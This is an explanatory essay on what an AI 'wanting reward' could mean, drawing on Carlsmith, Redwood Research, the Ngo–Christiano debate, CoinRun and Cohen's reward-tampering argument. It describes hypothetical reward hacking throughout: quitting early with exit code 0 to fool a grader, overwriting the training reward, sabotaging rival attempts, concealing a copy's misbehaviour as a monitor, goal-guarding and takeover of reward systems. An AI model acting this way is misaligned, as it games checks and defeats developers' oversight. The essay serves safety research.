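# Whether a reward signal has one correct reading

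## What is a reward signal, and what does it mean to read it one way or another?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, a procedure gives the result a numerical score, called the reward signal, and a learning rule adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play backgammon and Go, robots that walk and, more recently, large language models, which are programs that produce text after training on large amounts of writing. Developers now use it to make those models better at following instructions, doing mathematics and writing software.

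AI safety researchers often ask what would happen if a model trained in this way came to want reward. "Reward" is ambiguous in this question because, in a working training system, the number comes near the end of a chain of events, and an AI that wanted "reward" could want any event in that chain.

### The basic vocabulary

The policy is the rule that turns what a system observes into actions. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the text so far. We can treat either a single token or a whole answer as an action. The reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each state, action or outcome, and the reward signal is the number it produces on a given occasion.

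Training divides behaviour into episodes. In textbooks, an episode is one play of a game or one trip through a maze. Questions about what a model wants require a more precise definition. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AIs might behave well in training in order to gain power later, defines an episode as roughly the stretch of time beyond which a model can ignore the consequences of its actions without training penalising it. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead counts actions as one episode when they share a reward. If a model writes some code and then receives a separate score for reviewing it, the writing and the reviewing are two episodes, even when both are in one transcript.

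An action can affect rewards that arrive much later, so the standard theory credits each action with its return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Language-model training usually gives a single reward at the end of the episode. Without discounting, the return for every token in the answer is then that final reward.

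The formal theory also ties reward to goals through the "reward hypothesis", the claim that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list this among the field's largely unexamined assumptions and accept it only with qualifications. They cite a result by Bowling and colleagues that a reward function of the usual kind can capture a set of preferences only if those preferences obey five axioms. One axiom requires every pair of outcomes to be ranked, which excludes the preferences of anyone who thinks that happiness and justice cannot be weighed on one scale. This dispute is about which goals a designer can write down as rewards. It doesn't address what the number physically is, because the theory treats it as simply arriving from the environment, although in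 practice engineers have to build something that produces it.

### Where the number comes from

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three sources of reward used to train current language models: human feedback, checks that a program can run, and rubrics.

When training uses human feedback, people compare answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The reward model's scores are therefore estimates of human preference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that the policy, the model being trained, can find where the estimate is wrong.

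Automatic checks compute the reward instead of estimating it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives examples such as unit tests for code (small programs that run software on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones), exact matching of mathematical answers, and validators that check the format of an output. The same check gives the same score every time and takes little computation, but it only works for tasks with a checkable result.

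Rubrics are used to score tasks that have no single correct answer. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), a paper on training models to give feedback on essays, describes how they work. Developers write a list of criteria and give each a positive weight. Another language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, scoring it 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The weighted scores are then combined into one reward.

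In all three cases the learning rule receives only a number. It treats a 0.8 from a reward model the same way as a 0.8 from a rubric, although the first is a prediction about people and the second is a tally of a judge's decisions.

### A program that sorts names

Suppose developers ask a model for a program that sorts a list of names. A grader runs the program against tests the model cannot see, and gives a reward of 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts, and two of them pass. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) used a similar setup, training a small model on about 10,000 programming problems with eight attempts at each and a mixture of public and hidden tests.

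The average reward over the eight attempts is 2/8 = 0.25. The training system subtracts this average from each attempt's reward, so a passing attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and a failing one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. These differences are the advantages, and they set the weight of each attempt in the update:

change in θ ∝ Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here θ is the model's weights (its adjustable internal numbers), x is the request, yᵢ is the i-th attempt, Aᵢ is its advantage, and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model gives to that attempt. The expression after Aᵢ is the direction to move the weights to make attempt i more probable. The rule, a policy-gradient update, pushes the weights in that direction with strength 0.75 for each pass and in the opposite direction with strength 0.25 for each failure.

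Many systems use a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (*Structure Over Scale*, 2026). The standard deviation here is about 0.43, so the scaled values are roughly +1.73 and −0.58. *Ockhamareto* (2026) explains that the method makes attempts better than their group more likely and worse ones less likely, while a further term keeps the policy close to a reference copy.

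The same reward of 1 can therefore reinforce behaviour strongly, weakly or not at all, although reward and reinforcement usually rise together. If seven of the eight attempts had passed, each pass would have had an advantage of only +0.125 before scaling. If all eight had passed, every advantage would have been zero. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on models that repair software, points out that a model learns nothing from the reward in such uniform groups, even when the attempts differ greatly in quality.

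The same weights produce all of the model's behaviour, so an update that makes the two passing programs more likely also makes similar texts more likely, including answers to requests that never appeared in training. The formula does not determine which texts count as similar.

Laid out in order, a successful attempt goes through six steps:

1. The program is correct: it sorts names as the developers wanted.
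2. The hidden tests pass.
3. The grader outputs 1.
4. The training system stores the 1 and uses it in the update.
5. Similar actions become likelier.
6. The developers deploy the resulting model.

The reward process begins with checking the program and ends with changing the weights. It doesn't include the first step, which comes before the check, or the last step, which comes after the weights change.

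The result at one step does not guarantee the expected result at the next. A program that mishandles accented names is incorrect, yet it passes if no test contains an accent. The second and third steps can also differ in real code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, prints a minimal grader that runs the tests in a separate process and returns 1.0 if that process finishes with exit code 0, the usual sign of success. A submission that ended the process early with exit code 0 would also earn 1.0, even if no test had run. The book presents the listing as a teaching skeleton and says that a production system needs a hardened sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code. Redwood Research considers a later failure, in which a bug could let a program overwrite the number used in the update while the log still showed a low score. A stored 1 has no effect when the whole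 group has passed. The training score is also only one of many reasons behind developers' deployment decisions.

Such breaks are exceptions in a well-run training process. Carlsmith expects doing well according to one part of the process to correlate very tightly with doing well according to the others, and for most of his argument he lumps the parts together as "reward on the episode". This simplification is reasonable for predicting behaviour in training, but not once a model is in a situation where the parts diverge.

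### What the model observes

Textbook diagrams show an agent that receives a new observation and a reward after every action. The "agent" in those diagrams includes the learning rule. A language model in training is only the policy. Its weights stay fixed while it writes the sorting program. The grader runs after the last token, and the 1 goes to the software that adjusts the weights, so the model normally never reads it.

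The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* compares training to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, though none has ever been given a biscuit. The comparison is right that the model doesn't receive the reward, but it is less accurate about the mechanism, since a policy-gradient update adjusts one model in a computed direction rather than choosing among finished models.

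A model can still know or work out how the developers grade it. The request may mention tests or include a few public ones, and the model's pretraining text describes reinforcement learning, graders and reward models. Carlsmith, following Ajeya Cotra, another writer on AI risk, uses the term "situational awareness" for a model's understanding of the process that trains it. So a model may have a concept of reward, formed from text and inference, without ever having experienced a reward. If such a model wanted reward, what it wanted would depend on how it understood reward, for example as passing the tests, getting a high score from the grader, or having its current behaviour reinforced. These descriptions refer to different steps of the chain.

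### Readings, and three questions to keep apart

A reading of reward is an account of what exactly an AI that wanted reward would want. On one reading, it would want names to be sorted correctly, and on another, it would want a 1 in the training system's records. Here, an AI "wants" something if it chooses actions based on whether it expects them to bring that thing about, whatever else is true of its inner life.

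Arguments about readings go wrong most often by mixing up what the designers meant, what the set-up rewards and what the trained model wants.

The designers of the sorting task wanted a program that puts names in order, including names that nobody thought to test, but the set-up rewards whatever leads the grader to output 1. *Rate or Fate?* uses separate symbols for correctness and reward: z is 1 if an attempt is correct, and r is 1 if the checker rewards it. If a checker rewards 90% of correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones, the difference between those rates, 0.7, measures how well its reward tracks correctness. A difference of 1 means that z and r agree on every attempt, and a difference of 0 means that the reward carries no information about correctness.

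Even with a flawless checker, it is hard to say what a set-up rewards. Carlsmith distinguishes the process that gives rewards from the thing it rewards, which he calls the specified goal. To find the specified goal, we hold the reward process fixed and free of tampering, and ask what would earn reward in other circumstances. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, the specified goal is collecting gold coins. But Carlsmith doubts that a search for a single privileged specified goal would survive much scrutiny, because the result depends on where we take the reward process to begin. The sorting example supports his doubt, since nothing in the code marks where the process begins. If it begins when the grader reads the test results, it rewards passing the tests, but if it includes the tests themselves, it rewards something about the program, such as returning names in the right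 order.

What the trained model wants is a separate question. Reward need not become a goal for it, as the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues. The sorting model may have learned a habit of calling a standard sorting function, with no aim beyond the answer it is writing.

Alignment researchers have names for the two gaps between these questions. *Reward Function Design*, a collection of notes, uses "outer misalignment" for a mismatch between what the programmer intended and what the reward function rewards. One of its examples is a model that replaces the unit tests with code that always reports success. "Inner misalignment" is a mismatch between the reward function and what the trained system comes to pursue. The notes illustrate it with people who refuse an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. The brain's reward function would score the drug highly,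 but the values those people have learned count against it. Both labels are useful, but applying them requires knowing what the reward function rewards, and that can be described at several steps of the chain. The same model can therefore count as inner misaligned under one description of the reward and perfectly faithful under another.

One reading of a reward signal might be privileged in either of two senses. It could be correct, if some fact besides the interpreter's preference settled what the signal stands for, or likely, if training tended to produce models that act on it. The correct reading might not be the likely one. The designers' intention could settle that a 1 stands for a correctly sorted list, and training could still favour models that act to get a 1 stored, a reading nobody intended. Possible grounds for privileging a reading include the intention behind the task, the mathematics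 of the update, the training data, and the way a learning system generalises from them.

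## Which readings of reward are possible, and how would AIs pursuing them differ?

The steps from a correct sorting program to a deployed model usually happen together, so models pursuing different readings of reward would behave differently only in unusual situations, such as when a test is wrong or when a program can access its own stored score. To catalogue the readings, we need to ask what each kind of model would do in such situations.

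### Breaking the chain at each step

Suppose the hidden tests contain a mistake. Many programming languages compare letters by their numerical codes, which places É after Z. The developers used that comparison to produce the expected answers, so one test expects Émile to come after Zoe. The grader gives a 1 only if every test passes.

A model that wants the names in the right order puts Émile between David and Frank and earns 0. Carlsmith compares such a model to an engineer who is simply trying to build good widgets and gets good performance reviews because the reviewers value the same widgets. A model that wants the tests to pass puts Émile last, even if it knows that order is wrong. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. They point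 out that an agent that cares only about the correct tests misses the reward from the faulty ones.

A model that puts Émile last may want to pass tests, or it may want to give the developers what they want and be wrong about what that is. Mallen and Shlegeris think training could plausibly instil such a false belief instead of a new desire. The developers could tell the two apart by convincing the model that they want accented names in their proper places, because only a model that wanted to help them would then correct its program.

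A model can also do well in training with a goal that involves neither the intended task nor the tests. Carlsmith extends the gold-coin example to a model that learns to pursue gold objects in general. In a new environment where gold cupcakes are easier to find, it collects cupcakes and its reward falls. A sorting model with a similar fault might alphabetise a list that someone wanted in order of age. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and a model with this fault does not aim for a high score.

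A model that aims to make the grader output 1 has more options. With the skeleton grader described earlier, it can earn full reward by making its program quit early with exit code 0. This doesn't help a model that aims to make the tests pass, because no tests have run. If the grader is a person or a language model, the equivalent trick is to give a wrong answer that convinces the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, uses "reward-seeker" for a model that aims at its grader's judgement instead of the behaviour its designers intended.

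Alex Meinke, an AI safety researcher, deliberately leaves open whether "reward" for a reward-seeker means what the grader wants, what will update its weights, or the number in a particular memory location. Models with these different readings can behave identically until one of them gets access to the memory location.

Gao (2022), in *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, sorts the ways an agent can get an undeserved score by where it intervenes. An agent games the specification when it brings about a state of the world that scores well but that the designers didn't want, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test lists and prints stored answers. It can also tamper with the grader's inputs so that they match those from a real success, rewrite the grader, or change the signal that enters the learning algorithm. Gao uses "wireheading" only for the last of these, while *Does Self-Evaluation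 Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) applies the word to any manipulation of the measurement process. The 2025 paper separates manipulation from other reward hacking because developers can address a badly specified reward with a better specification, but manipulation calls for a different architecture.

A model's goal determines which of these interventions it would have reason to make. A commenter on Gao's post gives the example of a cleaning robot that loses reward whenever its camera detects rubbish. If the robot's goal is a high future reward signal, it can gain by destroying the camera, changing the reward function or intercepting the signal. If it instead judges each plan by how much rubbish will be left, it has no reason to do any of these.

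The stored score can also mean either the number in the log files or the number that the training system uses in the update. If a program can edit the log, a model pursuing a high logged score edits it, but the update still uses the 0, so the edit earns no reinforcement. A model pursuing a high number in the update would ignore the log and exploit any bug that exposed the number used there. Mallen and Shlegeris observe that a model pursuing a high logged score can do well in training as long as it can't reach the log, because passing the tests raises both numbers. The success of the logged-score reading in training therefore depends on the model's abilities and access as well as on the reward.

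Further along, a model might want its behaviour to become more likely. In the group-based training described earlier, how strongly an attempt is reinforced depends on how the other attempts do. If only one of eight attempts passes, its advantage is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, seven times the advantage each passing attempt gets when seven pass. A model that wants a reward of 1 is indifferent to the other attempts, but a model that wants strong reinforcement would prefer them to fail. Redwood Research calls a model that wants to outscore the alternatives a zero-sum reward-seeker, and notes that this kind of training would reinforce sabotaging the other attempts if a model found a way to do it.

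Reward can also be read as something that happens inside the model. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a "wireheader" that cares about patterns in its own internal activations that training has tied to success, which they compare to human emotions. Such a model would normally work hard at its tasks, but it would choose to enter an experience machine, a device that supplies the feeling of success without the success.

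### Three distinctions within a reading

Even if we know that a model cares about, say, the grader's score, we don't yet know what it will do. Carlsmith draws three further distinctions, which he calls hazy and hopes experiments will sharpen.

One distinction is between the reward a model will actually get and the reward it would get if the developers selected the episode for training. Suppose developers train on some of a model's conversations with users. An ordinary helpful answer has a 10% chance of selection and would earn 1 if selected. A strange answer that attracts reviewers' attention has a 90% chance of selection and would earn 0.5. If an unselected episode counts as zero, the expected actual reward is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the ordinary answer and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the strange one, so a model that pursues actual reward gives the strange answer. A model that pursues reward conditional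 on selection gives the ordinary answer, because it would earn 1 rather than 0.5.

The result for actual reward depends on where zero lies, and Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, has pointed out that the zero point is arbitrary. If the developers subtracted 2 from every reward, the two answers would earn −1 and −1.5, and the expected actual rewards would become −0.1 and −1.35. The model would then try to stay out of the training data. A training method that subtracts the group average would make the same updates on either scale. So a model that pursues actual reward must assign a value to unscored episodes, and these updates don't determine that value.

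Carlsmith also distinguishes a fixed reward process from a changeable one. A model trained in 2023 might want to behave in ways the 2023 process would score highly, and still want this in 2024. Or it might want a high score from whatever process the developers are using at the time. If the developers correct the faulty test in 2024, a model with the first goal still puts Émile last, while a model with the second starts putting him in the right place. The second goal gives a model a reason to predict changes in the process and perhaps to influence them. Carlsmith thinks this worrying goal is the more likely of the two, because continued training would work against a model that kept optimising for last year's grader.

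The remaining distinction is between a concrete process and an idealised one. A model with a concrete goal aims for a good score from the physical graders, which are particular people or programs on particular machines, so it has a fairly clear reason to interfere with them. A model with an idealised goal aims for actions those graders would score well, whether or not anyone runs them. Bribing the real graders wouldn't change that hypothetical verdict. Carlsmith is less sure what such a model would do, but he still worries that it might seek power for the reasons that apply to almost any goal. Meinke gives a more hopeful version, in which a model works out what a good reward model would reward in its present situation and, as a result, behaves well in unfamiliar circumstances.

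These distinctions overlap. If a model still follows the 2023 process after the developers have dismantled it, the model's goal is fixed, and it is also idealised because the process no longer runs.

### One action, one episode or every copy

A reading must also specify how much later rewards count. Redwood Research distinguishes models that pursue reward on the episode from models that pursue a high return on the current action, which gives later rewards less weight. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5 and a model must choose between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 3 one step later. A model pursuing reward on the episode would wait for the 3, but a model pursuing return on the current action would take the 2, because it values the later reward at only 1.5.

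| Choice | Return on the current action | Episode total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 now | 2 | 2 |
| 3 one step later | 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 3 |

A model maximising return takes the 2, while a model maximising total reward waits for the 3. Redwood Research uses "reward on the episode" only where a single reward arrives at the end, which is standard for language models. Without discounting, every action in such an episode then has the same return, so the two goals lead to the same behaviour.

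The goals can diverge again if developers adjust the reinforcement of individual actions. One training technique, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, adds an approval score to the return of each action. Redwood Research suggests that a model that cares only about the return on its current action might be less dangerous, since taking over the world in one action is close to impossible. Any larger plan would require the model to cooperate across actions, even though its goal would be different at each one. Redwood finds this only somewhat reassuring, because a model that gained control of the reward system could reward the earlier actions that had helped it do so while giving up almost nothing.

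The length of the episode matters for a similar reason. A model that is rewarded after building one small piece of software has little time to seize power. If it treats its whole deployment as a single episode, a takeover becomes a much more plausible way to get a high score.

On a wide reading, a model might want reward for every copy of itself. Carlsmith discusses a setup in which the designers call each day an episode, and each day's agent can either take a reward of 1 or pass a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. An agent that wants only today's reward takes the 1, and an agent that wants reward for all its successors passes on the 10. Carlsmith reports that in experiments by Krueger and colleagues on this type of problem, simple agents trained with policy gradients learned to keep the reward. But some agents trained with Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is from the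 rewards that have followed it, ended up cooperating almost 90% of the time. So calling a day an episode doesn't ensure that training favours caring only about that day.

A 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong tries to predict over what span language models would seek reward if they came to want it for its own sake. It begins with reasons to expect models to care beyond the episode. Pretraining text tends to refer to an AI system by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual, and developers train models to have a stable character. The analysis also cites an experiment in which researchers asked a model prone to reward hacking to write instructions for a classifier that would detect it. The model wrote weak instructions, although the classifier would not affect its current episode. The analysis treats this as weak evidence because the researchers had built the model to show reward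 hacking.

Training can push the other way when episodes affect one another. Suppose a model cheats on a coding task, and in a separate episode earns reward for honestly reporting what it did. A model that cares only about the present episode confesses, while one that cares about all its copies may keep quiet so that developers don't close the loophole, and lose the reward. Something similar can happen when several copies work on shared code and each is scored on its own part, because a copy that spends time helping another earns less reward. Under this pressure, a model might narrow its goal to the present episode, or it might keep the wider goal and learn to hide it during training, which the analysis calls goal-guarding.

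Among models that want reward, the analysis puts 55% on those that want it on the episode and 45% on those whose goals extend beyond the episode (25% that guard those goals and 20% that don't). It favours the episode mainly because near-future models will probably be poor at guarding goals, their sense of self seems easy to change, and some interaction between episodes seems likely.

They are one judgement, and Meinke disputes part of the reasoning behind it. Developers often train a model to hand parts of a task to copies of itself, or to continue working after a summary has replaced its earlier context. To succeed, the model has to treat the other copies' work as its own. Meinke expects current training to contain substantially more of these situations than ones that set copies against each other. If he is right, interaction between copies, which the analysis counts in favour of narrow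 goals, would mostly favour wider ones.

### A model that wants to be in use

The chain ends when the developers deploy a model. Redwood Research describes a deployment influence-seeker, a model that wants to be the one doing the work in deployment, even if that means getting less reward. It calls both this model and reward-seekers "fitness-seekers", meaning models that want influence over an AI's behaviour in deployment or something that closely causes it.

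Redwood Research proposes an experiment, the honest test, that could in theory distinguish a reward-seeker from an influence-seeker. Developers truthfully offer the model full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated container, and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker wants reward on the episode, so it should accept even if it knows the developers will then refuse to deploy it. An influence-seeker should decline and keep behaving well. But a refusal would be hard to interpret, because a reward-seeker might also decline if it didn't believe the offer.

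The two models could also differ as monitors. If developers use a model to watch another copy of itself, a model that cares about its own episode has no reason to hide the copy's misbehaviour. An influence-seeker might stay silent, reasoning that a report could lead the developers to withdraw both copies.

An influence-seeker can look like a schemer, Carlsmith's term for a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. But a typical influence-seeker wants influence through the next round of selection or the current deployment, whereas a schemer wants power for some longer-term purpose. Redwood Research doubts that this difference would last once a model was capable enough, because a model with total power would no longer have to worry about anyone replacing it.

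The table gives a situation that would help identify each of the main readings. Carlsmith's distinctions apply within many of the rows.

| Reading | Object wanted | Telling situation |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Names in the right order | A test expects the wrong order; the model sorts correctly and earns 0 |
| Tests | All hidden tests passing | A test expects the wrong order; the model reproduces the error |
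| Grader's verdict | An output of 1 | The grader trusts exit code 0; the model's program quits early |
| Logged score | A high number in the log | The log is editable; the model edits it, and the update still uses 0 |
| Training reward | A high number in the update | A bug exposes that number; the model overwrites it and ignores the log |
| Reinforcement | Its own behaviour becoming likelier | The model can affect rival attempts; it sabotages them |
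| Return on the action | High discounted reward after this action | With γ = 0.5, it takes 2 now over 3 one step later |
| Episode total | High summed reward in this episode | Given the same choice, it waits for the 3 |
| Reward for all copies | High reward across episodes | Reward for confessing would expose a loophole; the model stays silent |
| Deployment influence | Being the model in use | Developers honestly offer control of the reward; the model declines |

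### What reward could mean outside training

Most of a deployed model's work never receives a score. Ngo and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued about what wanting reward would mean during that unscored work. Ngo was objecting to Ajeya Cotra's argument that ordinary training, without specific countermeasures, would probably lead to an AI takeover. He objected in particular to how much attention Cotra gave to models that want reward.

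Ngo argued that reward is an unnatural concept for a model to adopt as a goal, since it doesn't apply outside training and, even in training, depends on the algorithm used. If a deployed model did want reward, he said, its priority in every unscored conversation would be to persuade the developers to add that conversation to the training data, which they would surely notice.

Christiano replied that reward often has a clear meaning in deployment. Developers sometimes train on a random sample of a model's real conversations, and the reward for any conversation is the score it would receive if it were in the sample. A third participant raised a more extreme case, asking what reward an episode has if an AI copies itself to a server elsewhere and the original laboratory then blows up. The place that stored the AI's reward no longer exists, and no algorithm is training the AI.

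Christiano granted that the concept is ambiguous in such cases, but denied that this undermined his claim about ordinary deployment. The other participant agreed that the question "what if we had sampled this?" is well defined for a model in ordinary use. Carlsmith's distinctions also help with the case of the exploded laboratory. A model that aims for an actual score from the original machines can no longer get one, but a model that aims for the score those graders would have given can still pursue its goal.

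Christiano and Ngo disagreed most sharply over conditional reward. Christiano expected training to produce models that maximise reward on the assumption that the episode will be used in training. Ngo offered a counterexample in which developers credibly tell a model that they will use an episode for training only if the model behaves badly. He argued that the kind of model Christiano expected would misbehave just enough to get the episode used. Christiano answered that the misbehaviour would receive a low reward, so training would teach the model to ignore its effect on selection and do whatever would score well if the developers used the episode.

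They were using "conditional" in different senses. All the episodes that enter training contain misbehaviour, so if we look only at those, the mildest misbehaviour scores best. If we instead suppose that the developers will train on the episode whatever the model does, good behaviour scores best.

The algorithm determines which sense training teaches. Suppose mild misbehaviour gets a reward of 0.3 and severe misbehaviour gets 0.1, while good behaviour would get 1 but never appears in the data. An algorithm that subtracts the average reward in the data, 0.2, gives mild misbehaviour an advantage of +0.1 and makes it more likely, much as Ngo feared. An algorithm that subtracts a prediction of 0.5, learned from ordinary episodes, gives advantages of −0.2 and −0.4 and makes both kinds less likely, as Christiano expected. Ngo was right that the meaning of reward can depend on details of the training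 method. But this example requires an odd selection rule that keeps good behaviour out of the data. Under random sampling, the two senses of "conditional" agree.

Redwood Research also asks how much a model's desire for reward matters once it thinks training is over. Some models might act as if they were in training however strong the evidence against it. Others might weight the desire by the probability that they are in training, so that other motives take over when this probability is low. Such a model might do better safety research in deployment than a pure reward-seeker if those motives are good, but it might become more dangerous if they include even a small desire for long-term power.

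Ngo also listed four versions of the goal that would not lead a model to hold power indefinitely:

- A model that wants the highest possible proportion of the available reward might rewrite the training algorithm to consider a single step, score perfectly on that step, and stop.
- A model that cares about avoiding low rewards on the particular computers used in training might destroy those computers and stop.
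- A model that wants to impress its critic, the program that evaluates it, might rewrite the critic to approve of everything and stop.
- A model that wants high reward for itself in this episode might seek power but never make copies of itself, and eventually lose coherence.

Ngo didn't think any of these was especially likely. He said that getting reward by taking over the training system is very different from getting it by doing tasks, and that we need an argument before assuming that a model trained to do tasks will generalise to takeover. Christiano replied that in all four cases the model seizes power and does something harmful, even if it doesn't care about keeping control afterwards. If developers responded by training it not to take over their computers, he expected the result to be a model that took power and kept it. Ngo doubted this, because a few examples of attempted takeovers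 would have little influence compared with the rest of training, and might teach only a narrow rule against taking over data centres.

Christiano's reply shows that ambiguity doesn't make the goal harmless. All four of Ngo's models interfere with systems that people need to control, and developers wouldn't know in advance which model they had. But whether a seizure of control is brief or permanent still matters, since people may be able to recover from a brief one. Christiano suggested that AIs might grab power in non-catastrophic ways that gave developers a chance to correct course. Neither he nor Ngo settled the empirical question of whether further training would turn such incidents into lasting control.

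Christiano's claim that all the versions he could see lead to the same danger is most persuasive when the model wants a score or a machine that it could control, and cares about enough future steps to carry out a plan. The claim is weaker for a model that cares about a single action or about the verdict of imagined graders, and it doesn't extend to a model that just wants names to be in order. Christiano accepted a similar exception for models driven by a collection of habits that come well before reward in the causal chain, and said that Ngo's objection was much stronger for those models. Late in the exchange, Ngo narrowed his position. He found it plausible that a model would want reward within an episode, and was sceptical mainly that a model would want it over the long term for its own sake.

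Both sides assumed that a model would carry roughly the same goal from training into deployment, but a capable model might reconsider its goal. Redwood Research expects desires for reward or influence to be unstable when a model reflects on them, because those concepts apply poorly to situations such as having complete control of the reward process. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen cautions that his earlier account leaves out reflection, which might be the main cause of what AIs want.

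## Why can training data fail to separate the readings?

If correct work, passing tests and high scores always occur together in training, a model whose goal is to put the names in order and a model whose goal is to pass the tests write the same programs, earn the same rewards and receive the same updates. The simplest demonstration comes from a video game in which the rival goals are an object and a place, so it shows how data can fail to separate two goals without raising questions about reward signals.

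### A coin that was always on the right

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game for measuring how well agents handle levels they were not trained on. A program generates the levels. The character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and obstacles stand in between. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and only collecting the coin earns reward.

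In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used a policy-gradient method to train agents from screen pixels on levels where the coin always lay beside the wall at the right-hand end. They then put the coin in random reachable places and ran the agents without further training. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

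On every training level, a character that reached the right-hand end also got the coin. The rewards for "collect the coin" and "go right" were therefore identical and favoured neither reading. Going right seems to have been easier to learn.

An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate means little without a comparison. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. When the coin was moved, this agent collected it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* suggests that the extra 3.63 percentage points could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

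"Go right" and "go to the end wall" also coincide in training, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to see which the agent had learned. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The training method also used a critic, a network that learns to predict future reward and whose predictions guide the policy's updates. In a typical episode, the critic gave its highest value to the position just before the wall, and across many images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. Trained on the same rewards, the policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, neither of which was the intended goal.

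Agents missed the coin far less often in the test when the researchers separated the goals in just 2% of training levels by placing the coin at random. More randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the resulting agent could cope with coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then trained others with the cheese placed randomly in a region around that corner. The second group still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large, even though heading for the corner no longer guaranteed a reward.

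Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that if the training levels that separate a wrong goal from the right one are rare, they may not be enough to rule out the wrong goal. Suppose the return on any level lies between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of training levels separates the two goals. On all the other levels, the best way to pursue the wrong goal is also a best way to pursue the right one, so an agent with the wrong goal loses nothing. On the separating levels it loses at most 1, so its average loss is at most α.

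In practice, training stops somewhat short of the best possible policy, say within ε of it. If α, the share of levels that separate the readings, is no larger than ε, training can produce a policy with the wrong goal. For example, if 2% of levels separate the readings, such a policy falls at most 0.02 short of the optimum, so a training run that stops anywhere within 0.03 of the optimum could produce it.

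The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. It doesn't model which policies a learning system tends to find, and the CoinRun agents improved greatly when separating levels appeared at exactly that rate. The amount of evidence needed depends on both the learner and the data.

Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to one in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Two reward functions can fit all the behaviour an observer has seen and still lead to different behaviour in other situations. Observing those situations can distinguish the two functions, unlike functions that are mathematically equivalent.

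### The box and the camera

The same gap can open between a fact and the number that reports it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) writes the relation between them as

r = d(ř)

A judge assigns the number ř to an outcome, the agent receives the number r, and d is whatever happens to the number on the way. In chess, ř might be 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. While the equipment works, d changes nothing and r equals ř. If the agent has altered its reward sensor to report 1 every time, r is 1 even after a loss. The agent sees only r, so as long as nobody has interfered with the equipment, its experience fits both the reading that a high ř matters and the reading that a high r matters.

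Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that this ambiguity gives a capable agent a reason to interfere. They analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. Cohen explains the argument step by step in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

He begins with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which accurately measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The box removes the difficulty of measuring what people care about. But the number still has to reach the agent, so the developers point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent isn't told how the world works, so it has to learn a model that predicts which rewards will follow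 its actions, and it uses this model to plan.

Two models fit the agent's past rewards equally well. In the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, while in the proximal model it equals the number the camera records. The names refer to distance from the agent's own computation. Other models are even closer, such as one in which reward equals the number sent down the wire after the program has read the digits.

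Cohen uses six assumptions to get from this ambiguity to a dangerous agent:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must work out in the first few plays what earns reward in each game.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. If one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than another and only the next five rewards matter, it doesn't bother with a test. If both are plausible and a test is cheap, it runs the test.
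3. The agent doesn't start out regarding the distal model as overwhelmingly more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments cost little compared with what the agent could gain from them.
5. The agent has enough possible actions that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward, which Cohen takes to mean taking over the world.
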